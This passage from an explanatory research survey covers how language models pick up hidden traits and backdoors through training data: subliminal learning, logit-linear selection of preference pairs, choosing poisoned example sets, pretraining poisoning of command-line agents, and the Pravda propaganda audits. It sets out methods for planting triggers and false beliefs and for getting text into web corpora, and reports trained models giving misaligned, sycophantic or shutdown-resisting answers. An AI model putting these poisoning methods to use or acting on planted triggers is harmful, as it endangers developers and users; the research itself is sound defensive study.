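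In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove that, among all possible system prompts, the teacher's own fits its output best on average. The lists therefore carry information about the trait even if the student never acquires it. Two Llama models hardly changed with the standard training method, but both acquired the trait when Hu and colleagues either added sixteen random tokens to the student's system prompt during training and testing, or trained only the table that converts tokens into vectors.

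These explanations are mostly compatible. The trait is present in a few tokens of the data, and the details of training determine whether the student picks it up. Number lists would be an unreliable way to influence a stranger's model, since anyone trying this would have to know its base model and have some luck with its training settings.

### From writing the data to choosing it

In the experiments described so far, the biased model wrote the training data. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased student wrote it. The student produced five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the same model, the judge, then scored each list by how much a cat-loving system prompt raised the list's log-probability. The highest-scoring list became the preferred response, and the lowest-scoring list became the rejected one.

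The judge made only one yes-or-no decision per pair, but preference training on the pairs raised the student's measured preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control. Training with the labels swapped lowered it by 7.9 points. The results were weakest for pandas.

Selecting training examples also works with images. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026), selecting among almost identical images was enough to shift several models towards camels or oaks, depending on the selector's preference. The shift doesn't always change a model's answers. When the target was Ronald Reagan among eight US presidents, his share of the probability in Google's Gemma 4 rose from 2.4% to 4.5%, but the model never named him and answered Lincoln about 70% of the time.

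### The score in logit-linear selection

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large collection of ordinary preference data assembled to train helpful assistants. Its method, logit-linear selection, keeps some of the preference pairs and drops the rest, without writing new ones or changing any labels.

The selector describes the desired behaviour in a system prompt s, such as "You really love owls". For each prompt p with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻, a language model then computes

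score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

The first bracket is the gap between the two responses when the model has the system prompt, and the second is the gap when it doesn't. The score is the amount by which the system prompt widens the gap. Suppose that for two answers to a question about tax returns, the numbers are as follows:

| | log P(preferred) | log P(rejected) | Gap |
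|---|---|---|---|
| Without the owl prompt | −40 | −42 | 2 |
| With the owl prompt | −41 | −43.5 | 2.5 |

The owl prompt makes both answers less likely, as expected, but it reduces the probability of the rejected one by a larger factor. The score of 0.5 means the prompt multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 1.65. Neither answer needs to mention an owl. The difference may come from a slightly warmer tone in the preferred answer, or from something no human reader could identify.

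Long responses can get large scores simply because they contain more tokens. According to Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), slides from a reading group, the method therefore divides each score by the length of the responses. It then discards pairs with negative scores and keeps a fixed share of the pairs, taking the highest scores first.

### The low-rank assumption

To explain why training on these pairs should produce a love of owls, Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that a language model's log-probabilities have a simple structure:

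log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is a vector, or list of numbers, that depends only on the system prompt, and ψ(p, r) is a vector of the same length that depends only on the prompt and the response. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results.

A language model's log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible system prompt and a column for every possible pair of prompt and response. This table is assumed to have low rank, which means that one short vector per row and one per column are enough to reconstruct the cells. Vectors with about 10,000 entries already capture most of the structure, which is very few entries compared with the number of possible texts.

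This structure has been observed in real models, but their design doesn't guarantee it. The lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026) summarise evidence from earlier work by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, who measured parts of such tables in a range of modern models and found that the reconstruction error falls steadily as the vectors get longer. The structure is absent in an untrained network and appears during pretraining. They also used it to write a sensible continuation of one text by combining a model's outputs for unrelated or nonsensical texts.

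### Why fine-tuning moves the model

Write φ(∅) for the vector that belongs to an empty system prompt. The effect of the owl prompt is then a direction,

v = φ(s) − φ(∅)

and if we put the assumption into the formula for the score, we get

score ≈ v · (ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻))

Each preference pair is now a single vector, the difference between its two responses, and the score measures how far this vector points in the owl direction.

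The student trains on the selected pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one without the second model that older methods use. If we ignore a term that keeps the student close to its starting point, the training maximises

sum over pairs of [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)] ≈ φ(∅) · D

where D is the sum of all the difference vectors. Aden-Ali and colleagues add a second assumption, that training hardly changes the vectors ψ and mostly moves φ(∅). The quickest way to increase the inner product is to move φ(∅) along D. Every selected pair has a positive score, so D has a positive overlap with v, and training moves the model partly in the owl direction.

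This movement also affects responses to prompts outside the training set. For a new question p and answer r, the log-probability changes by (new φ(∅) − old φ(∅)) · ψ(p, r). The owl prompt would have changed it by v · ψ(p, r). If new φ(∅) − old φ(∅) and v have similar directions, the student behaves as though it had the owl prompt, which it has never received.

The same reasoning applies to the number lists. A teacher with the owl prompt tends to write lists that are slightly more likely with the prompt than without it, so most of its lists have a small positive overlap with v.

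### How weak effects accumulate

Suppose that an example's alignment with the target direction averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1. If the alignments follow a normal distribution, 50.8% of the examples point towards the target and 49.2% point away from it. Someone reading a few of them has no chance of noticing. The total behaves differently, because the average effect grows in proportion to the number of examples n, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √n:

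| Examples | Expected sum | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 |
| 25,000 | 500 | 158 |

With 100 examples the effect is too small to distinguish from the noise, but with 25,000 it is more than three times as large as the noise. The calculation assumes that the examples vary independently, so it would not hold for copies of one example.

In practice, the selector keeps only the highest-scoring pairs, so selection is much less subtle than this by the selector's own measure. The small average may better describe what happens in a student from another model family, whose vectors only partly agree with the selector's.

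Shetty (2026) also states a formal version in a lecture on the work, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. It assumes that the low-rank structure holds and that the selecting model is close to the student before training. Under these assumptions, if a student comes near the best possible DPO loss on the selected pairs, the changes in its preferences correlate with those the system prompt would have caused, and the correlation can't become arbitrarily small. This doesn't guarantee that the student will talk about owls, and the assumptions are only approximately true.

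### Animals, languages and an evil ruler

The experiments used Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset. The researchers scored its pairs with OLMo-2-7B and kept the top tenth. They removed examples directly related to the target behaviour, fine-tuned several models on the rest, and tested them without a system prompt.

When the target was an animal, the researchers deleted every training example that mentioned it. They then gave the trained models ten everyday requests, such as explaining personal budgeting, and collected 100 answers to each. The models mentioned the animal unprompted. One answer compared a budget to a garden and warned about "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill.

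In the language test, the researchers used a system prompt to make the selecting model answer everything in a certain language, and they restricted the training data to English. Models trained on the selected English pairs then answered English questions in that language. This is the most convincing of the three tests, since a program can easily check that the data contains no Spanish, and a Spanish answer is easy to tell from an English one. The test also shows a limit of selection, because the models already knew Spanish from pretraining and the selected pairs only made them use it.

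The third system prompt described an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity. Another language model judged that students trained on the selected pairs gave more misaligned answers. One student, asked how it would deal with challenges to its authority as the ruler of a kingdom, recommended harshly punishing dissent and rewriting public narratives. Because the question prompts the model to play a despot, this answer is less alarming than the same attitude would be in a conversation about budgeting. Related examples are also harder to filter out here, because no list of words identifies a persona.

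Hu and colleagues reproduced the central result using a much smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, to select the pairs. From 740,000 pairs they selected 25,000, or 3.4%, for sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) and another 25,000 for misalignment. DPO on each set increased the corresponding trait compared with both the untrained models and models trained on randomly chosen pairs. The comparison with random pairs shows that the choice of pairs, rather than preference training in general, caused the change.

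In both studies, pairs that one model had selected also changed models from other families. Hu and colleagues trained the selecting model as well as Llama, Qwen and two other unrelated models. Number lists mostly don't have this effect across families. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the transfer by assuming that different models share roughly the same vectors ψ. Models probably have more in common on real questions and answers than on random digits, since every model has to learn what the answers mean. Someone who wants to influence a model therefore doesn't need to know which one it is, as long as its developers train on the selected data.

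It is still unclear whether low rank is the real reason. The theory treats number lists and selected preference pairs as two cases of one mechanism. But in experiments that tuned the learning rate for each LoRA rank, transfer through a limited set of number lists weakened as the rank rose, while transfer through selected pairs strengthened in most tests. The low-rank explanation doesn't predict this difference.

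### Ordinary fine-tuning data

The method can also score examples in datasets with one response per prompt, using log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p). Aden-Ali and colleagues expect this version to work less well. Such datasets are less varied, and all their examples push the model towards the same intended behaviour, such as solving mathematics problems, which can hide the effect being selected for. In preference data, subtracting one response's vector from the other's cancels much of what the two responses share.

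*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on eight behaviours, including resistance to being shut down and a 19th-century persona, with one dataset of about 150 examples for each. Four of the eight datasets raised the behaviour clearly above its normal rate. The small datasets made this a hard test, because with the figures used above, 150 examples would give an expected sum of 3 against random variation of about 12.

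Ye and colleagues got much further with methods that write or rewrite whole datasets and keep the ones that work. These methods produced 6,575 datasets that raise one of the eight behaviours, and a language model judge rated many of them as natural as real training data. When machine learning researchers read a sample of the datasets and named a behaviour that each would produce, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. One dataset consisted of everyday questions with no connection to distress, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. Of all the datasets, 72% had the intended effect on all five other models tested, but this fell to 53% for the datasets whose effect was hardest to predict.

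Most of these datasets contain newly written text, so they don't show what selection alone can do. They do suggest that harmless-looking data with side effects is common and that the earlier cases were not flukes. However, the effects are often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again.

### When effects don't simply add

Logit-linear selection scores every pair separately and assumes that the effects add up. This approximation is reasonable for thousands of tiny effects but can fail badly for a handful of strong ones, as experiments on backdoors show. A backdoor is a behaviour that a trained model shows only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An attacker can plant one by data poisoning, which means adding, altering or selecting training data to change the model's behaviour. The attack success rate is the share of test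 inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour.

Researchers usually test how vulnerable a model is by fixing the trigger, the behaviour and the number of poisoned examples, and drawing the examples at random from a pool. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept these fixed, along with the model and its clean training data, and varied only which examples they drew. Across three backdoors in Llama-3-8B, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

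The three planted behaviours were refusing harmless requests, answering with a destructive computer command, and agreeing to harmful requests. This table compares random sets with sets that Muhamed and colleagues chose deliberately, using no more than 1,500 training runs for each backdoor:

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Average random set | Best of 1,500 random sets | Deliberately chosen set |
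|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4 | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Command | 5 | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Compliance | 2 | 28% | 52% | 67% |

To choose a set, they trained a small language model to predict from a set's full text how well it would work, then tested the most promising candidates. Methods that rate each example separately and add up the ratings did worse, even with the same number of training runs. The best of these averaged 56% across the three backdoors, compared with 77% for choosing whole sets.

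Muhamed and colleagues express the difference as a formula. For a set of poisoned examples,

success = c + (sum of a_i over the examples) + (sum of b_ij over all pairs of examples) + …

where c is a constant, a_i is the effect of example i alone and b_ij is the extra effect of having i and j together. An additive method keeps only the first sum. If b_ij is negative, the two examples are redundant, since together they achieve less than the sum of their separate effects. If it is positive, they are complementary.

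For the refusal backdoor, Muhamed and colleagues built up a set of examples by adding the one that helped most at each step. The success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that worked best individually reached only 49% together, and four copies of the single best example reached 0%.

The sudden rise doesn't by itself refute the additive picture. Suppose the log-odds of a refusal start at −7 and each example adds exactly 2. The probability of a refusal is then 5% after two examples, 27% after three and 73% after four. Each example adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the probability stays near zero until the log-odds get close to zero.

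If effects added, four copies of the best example would do at least as well as any other set of four, but they failed. The copies probably failed because they all contain the same request. The words of that request predict the refusal just as well as the trigger does, so the model can fit the data by memorising the request. When the requests differ, the trigger is the main feature the examples share. The set that reached 76% fits this explanation, because its requests covered astronomy, literature, linguistics and current events.

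Raising an additive score can even make an attack weaker. In tests on a small model, Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool from 900 examples to 50,000, which let the additive method find sets with higher total ratings. Its success rate fell from 36% to 16%, while the success rate of the method that evaluated whole sets rose from 60% to 68%.

Logit-linear selection could have the same weakness, because it may fill a dataset with pairs that all push the model in the same way. Its published results may therefore understate how strong an effect careful selection can have.

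### Why random tests understate the worst case

A random test estimates how well a typical set of poisoned examples works, but an attacker needs only one effective set. Suppose one set in a hundred is highly effective. A developer who tries ten random sets has a 10% chance of finding one, and would have to try about 300 to have a 95% chance. An attacker who knows what to look for can choose one directly.

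An exhaustive search is infeasible because there are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine examples from a pool of 900, and testing each set requires a complete training run. A random search can greatly underestimate the worst case. For the refusal backdoor, a developer who tested 1,500 random sets would have estimated the worst case at 39%, but the same pool contained sets that reached 76% or more.

An attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. Muhamed and colleagues repeated the refusal attack on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, using only a commercial fine-tuning service. Random pairs of poisoned examples succeeded 16% of the time on average, and the best of 200 reached 46%, but a chosen pair reached 72%. Sets chosen for one model are less dependable on others. Sets chosen for Llama-3-8B beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine other models for refusal and compliance,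 and on four of nine for the command.

The range from 3% to 80% is not typical of poisoning in general. Muhamed and colleagues used clean datasets of at most 1,000 examples and the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any noticeable effect, which is where the choice of examples matters most. With many more poisoned examples, even random sets might succeed, and choosing them carefully would help less.

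More clean data can suppress the attack, but this too depends on the details of training. Doubling the clean data without changing the poisoned examples reduced the success rate to 0% when training processed all the data at every step. With the more common procedure, which processes a small random batch at each step, individual runs on the same data still had success rates as high as 71%.

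## Planted text: triggers and false claims

Muhamed and colleagues put their poisoned examples directly into a small fine-tuning dataset. Few outsiders could do that to a commercial model, because developers usually assemble such data in private. But anyone can publish text on the web, where developers collect much of their pretraining data. Recent experiments therefore measure how much planted text it takes to change a model, and test whether the change survives the later training that turns the model into a product. Whether planted text would reach a real training set is a separate question.

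### A backdoor as a planted correlation

A backdoor is a correlation planted in the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some examples and gives them all the same response, such as the label "negative". *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that this correlation is the same kind as the one between the word "nobody" and the label "contradiction" in SNLI, but far stronger.

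Their evidence is the z-score that Gardner and colleagues use to find biased words. Suppose half of the reviews in a dataset are negative, and an attacker adds a nonsense word to n reviews, all labelled negative. Every occurrence of the word then goes with that label, so p̂ is 1 and

z = (1 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n) = √n

He et al. poisoned 20% of the training data for several BERT classifiers. A word planted in a fifth of their 67,349-example sentiment dataset would have a z of about 116. The most extreme words in the poisoned datasets usually lay at least 18 standard deviations from the average word. When the triggers were rare words, discarding every example that contained such an outlier removed all the poisoned examples from the four datasets.

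A backdoor is also harder to detect with ordinary tests than an accidental shortcut. Some customers do complain about the ambience, so a model that treats ambience as praise makes mistakes that an ordinary test can reveal. A trigger that occurs only in the planted text causes no mistakes on ordinary reviews. The model can classify those reviews by their content and score well on the test, yet still respond to the trigger.

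The z-score is less helpful when an attacker plants fewer examples. It would be about 16 with 250 planted examples but only about 2.2 with five, and many harmless words score above 2.2. Pretraining text also has no labels to count words against.

Early attacks on language models mostly targeted the later stages of training. In 2023, for example, Wan and colleagues planted backdoors through the data for instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, and their backdoors could persist through later fine-tuning.

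### 250 documents

In a large training corpus, 0.1% is a lot of text. By a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million. If an attacker always needed a fixed share of the corpus, larger models would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack needs nearly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the size of the model or its training corpus. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double the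 usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, which made 72 models in total.

To measure the effect, they compared the perplexity of the models' writing with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

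The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

One reason clean text doesn't dilute the attack is that the best prediction after a context depends only on the places in the corpus where that context occurs. An attacker who uses a string nobody else writes controls the prediction that follows it, however large the corpus grows. Why 250 documents are enough and 100 are too few depends on how fast a network learns from rare examples, which this argument doesn't address. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models tend to need fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

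They found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one set of experiments, they continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. In both cases, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data.

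The figure of 250, however, is little guide to how many documents a more complicated behaviour would need. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, which is about the least useful thing an attacker could plant, because they could measure it without further training. Their models also did not go through the instruction and safety training that a released chatbot receives. The German backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean text, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

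### From web text to an agent's actions

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed a more dangerous backdoor through the whole of training. This is a different group from the Hu, Koyejo and Potts who studied number lists. They trained command-line agents, which are models whose output a program runs as commands on the user's computer. The planted behaviour was a command that would let the attacker run any code on that computer.

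They trained three models from scratch with Qwen's architecture, each on the same 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. All later training was clean and consisted of fine-tuning on shell tasks and general instructions, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The attacker in this scenario can add text to the pretraining corpus but knows nothing else about how the developer trains the model.

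The main experiment used what they call an ordinary-string trigger, which can turn up in a user's own request without any action by the attacker. In this case it was a company's name inside a file path. The table gives the average attack success rate over three training runs, after all the clean training:

| Parameters | Any success in 32 attempts | Single attempt | Range of single-attempt rates |
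|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0–1.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 1.5–25.7% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 37.2–61.8% |

For the first of these rates, the researchers drew 32 responses to each request and counted the request as a success if at least one response contained the malicious command. They justify this measure by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt rate is closer to one user's risk from one request, and it is still about one in two for the largest model.

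Attempts on the same request are far from independent. If every request to the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a 10.9% chance of success on each attempt, more than 97% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but only 52% did. The backdoor evidently fires easily on some requests and in some training runs, and rarely in others.

The rise with model size is steep, although only three sizes were tested. On the 32-attempt measure, the results for the two smaller models overlap, with one 0.6-billion-parameter run reaching 30.6% and one 1.7-billion-parameter run reaching only 24.4%. All three runs of the largest model scored higher than any run of the smaller ones. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are much larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but nobody has tested this.

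Fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor work more often instead of removing it. Straight after pretraining, the largest model produced the command at least once on 30.2% of requests. This rose to 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning and hardly changed in the two later stages. According to the researchers, the model could not use what it had learned until fine-tuning taught it the format in which agents receive and answer requests. Poisoned and clean models did about equally well on ordinary tasks, so those scores did not reveal the backdoor.

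They also tried a rare-string trigger, a string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it where the agent will read it. The rare string worked much less well, with 10.5% on the 32-attempt measure and 1.8% on a single attempt for the largest model. Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary strings are the more dangerous triggers. They may be right, but the two tests also used different requests. The rare string appeared in text attached to unrelated shell tasks, from which the researchers had removed anything about downloading or installing software. The file paths appeared in requests to set something up, where running a script is natural. The control prompts were also general shell tasks, not the same set-up requests without the company's name, so it's hard to say how much of the 92.7% is due to the name and how much to the kind of request.

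The amount of planted text was also much larger than in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues report that 0.0005% of the corpus corresponds to 2,500 documents, so 0.1% must be about half a million. They also tried smaller amounts, using the rare string and a single run of the largest model. The 32-attempt success rate fell from 20.0% at the full amount to 0.8% at a tenth of it and 1.4% at 2,500 documents. The backdoor was still present, since the rate without the trigger was zero, but a few hundred documents would probably not have achieved much. So the near-constant count may hold for simple behaviours, but we can't infer the count for harder ones from it.

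### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents in two ways. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Declarations stated in ordinary technical prose that the trigger calls for the command, as if this were an established fact about some system. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, declarations succeeded on 92.7% of requests on the 32-attempt measure, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations, even though demonstrations show the model exactly what to do.

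The researchers offer a possible explanation. A demonstration teaches the model a way of responding in a conversation, and clean fine-tuning overwrites this habit with thousands of conversations in which the assistant responds differently. A declaration teaches something more like a belief about what a situation requires. Clean fine-tuning teaches the model how to use its tools but never contradicts that belief, so the model uses the tools to act on it.

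If this is correct, it is evidence against the sceptics' view that a model only repeats causal statements from its training data. The model was trained on statements of the form "this leads to that" and acted on them in a format that the statements never used. Unlike Lampinen and colleagues' agents, which learned explanations alongside the behaviour, it learned the rule from documents and the general skill of acting from separate, clean data.

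However, the experiment doesn't show that the model understood the rule as a cause. The command was a fixed string, so a model could produce it because the two strings had appeared close together in many documents, without representing any claim that one leads to the other. The declarations also came in 50 styles of document, compared with 20 for the demonstrations, and variety alone may help an association carry over to new settings.

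A better test would check whether the model draws conclusions that the documents don't state. For instance, if the documents say that a certain type of system needs a particular repair and give the reason, the test could check whether the model avoids that repair on a system where the reason doesn't apply. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant a behaviour that is more than a memorised string.

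### False claims without a trigger

An attacker who wants to spread a false belief doesn't need a trigger, because anyone who asks about the subject may get the false answer. This makes the attack more useful for propaganda but also easier to notice, since a developer can ask the model about the subject.

In the best-known example, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025) planted false medical articles in The Pile, a widely used public training dataset. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their central result: replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. Another language model wrote the million tokens, as 2,000 articles, for five US dollars.

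According to NYU Langone, where the work took place, the usual public benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned ones. This isn't very surprising, because a general examination contains few questions about any one topic, so a model can be wrong about vaccines and still get a good score. The 4.8% increase in harm is modest, though, and far smaller than it would be if the model opposed vaccination whenever someone asked.

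Later training can weaken planted opinions considerably. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as one carmaker over another. Then they gave the model pairs of statements that were identical except that the two names had changed places, and recorded how often it found the attacker's version more likely. A neutral model should do so about half the time. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the preference rose by these amounts, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size:

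| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

All the models learned the preference, and after pretraining its strength barely depended on model size. But the larger models lost more of it during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their agents, where size made the backdoor more likely to survive.

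The planted text may account for some of this. Graf and colleagues used questions followed by answers, which resemble the demonstrations that performed so poorly in the other experiment. They also used only 40 of them for each pair of rivals, so each must have occurred many thousands of times in the larger corpora, whereas Hu and colleagues wrote documents on thousands of different topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations also gives a model many examples of answering questions impartially, but none of ignoring a trigger, because the trigger never appears in the clean data. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

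### Getting text into a corpus

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the planted text into the corpus themselves, but a real attacker has to get it there from outside. Carlini and colleagues (2024), whose work Graf and colleagues summarise, demonstrated two practical ways to do this. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and developers download the pages themselves. If the owner of an address lets it lapse, an attacker can buy it and decide what later downloads contain. An attacker can also edit a source that nearly all developers use, such as Wikipedia.

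Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one recent open corpus, however, so Graf and colleagues looked at comments on ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page would end up in a training set, as the product of three shares:

- 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments survived the step that turns a web page into plain text.
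- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

They note that this would affect more documents than Wikipedia contains. That is true only if the attacker tries every page on the web, so the number of pages tried per document placed is more informative. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, a number that automated commenting could reach. Placing half a million, as in the agent experiment, would mean trying nearly 400 million pages.

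These estimates come from a simulation. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in saved web pages with planted text rather than posting on real websites. Many sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show, and commercial developers may filter more strictly than the open pipeline used in the study. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, rewriting removed the more artificial kinds of poison, but about two thirds of the planted opinions survived, because a false claim in normal prose looks like any other claim and a good paraphrase preserves it.

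### The Pravda network

The most prominent real case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, reports that the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites seem to have few readers. The Decoder reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 daily visitors. Several organisations have therefore concluded that the sites are aimed at AI models, and call the tactic "LLM grooming".

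Such a site can affect a chatbot's answers in two ways. Its articles may enter the training data and change the model's parameters, or the chatbot may find and use one of them when it searches the web for an answer. The effect on the reader can be the same, but a company can block a site from its search tool at once, whereas it can't easily remove what a model has learned.

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reports an audit of ten chatbots conducted for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. When tested on 15 false stories that the network had spread, the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. The report's summary refers to infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the false stories came through live search, though many people took the result as proof that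 Russia had poisoned the models' training data.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tried to check NewsGuard's finding. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times in each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on it. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

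Nearly all the citations came from questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps data voids. When no reliable source discusses a subject, the search tool returns whatever exists. The researchers take this pattern as evidence against grooming, because they would expect successful grooming to produce citations on all kinds of questions. That argument is reasonable for search, but we can infer little from it about training, since a model that had absorbed a false claim during pretraining could repeat it without citing anything. Data voids also don't rule out manipulation, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps whether or not it aims at them.

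Newer audits have not settled on one rate. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, which GDI published in October 2026, reports much higher figures than Alyukov and colleagues found. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report low ones from by far the largest test, with nearly 90,000 answers. Most of the disagreement disappears once we look at what each group asked:

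| Audit | Questions | Answers that repeated the claims or narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, some broad and some obscure | 5% |
| GDI | contested topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% (two models) |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and from news about Ukraine | under 10% |

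GDI looked for subjects on which chatbots would have nothing better to cite, so its figures show how bad the problem can get, not how often users encounter it. Greene and Shapiro's results are the better guide to what most people see. Their figure is for questions based on the Kremlin's own narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

Language also makes a large difference. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) examined 18,263 answers from AI search assistants about that year's Latvian election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest went to open Russian state media and institutions. The citations were most common on well-documented topics,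 so data voids can't be the whole explanation. The researchers mainly blame how the assistants select sources, partly because the rate did not rise before the election.

There is much less direct evidence about training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training text. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. To find out whether a model had absorbed such material, the researchers gave the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. But this model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so they couldn't test the Pravda material itself.

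They could test older propaganda. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that campaign's pages. So a text's presence in a public archive doesn't guarantee that a model has learned it. And a model that can continue an article from its first sentence may not repeat the article's claims when someone asks a question.

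DFRLab nevertheless expects this much propaganda to skew future models, and mentions the finding that 250 documents can compromise a large model. The comparison is weak because those documents relied on a trigger that appeared nowhere else in the corpus. The attacker had in effect created a data void, where no other text competed with the planted documents. Articles about the war in Ukraine compete with an enormous amount of other reporting. If planted text does change which claims models treat as true, the effect should be strongest on subjects that almost nobody else writes about, or in languages with little text.

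To settle the matter, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether the corpus includes the Pravda network's articles, and question both with web search switched off. No published audit of the network has done this. *TildeOpen LLM* reports removing the network's sites from the training data. Among the reasons, it cites NewsGuard's figure of one third, which doesn't distinguish the effects of training from those of search. The precaution has little downside, but that figure is not evidence that it was needed.

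## How surrounding data decides what a behaviour is tied to

What a model learns from an example depends on the other examples it trains on. Hu and colleagues found that the same planted documents had more effect after clean fine-tuning than before it. One reason for this dependence is an attribution problem, which arises when a behaviour, a task and an incidental cue always occur together.

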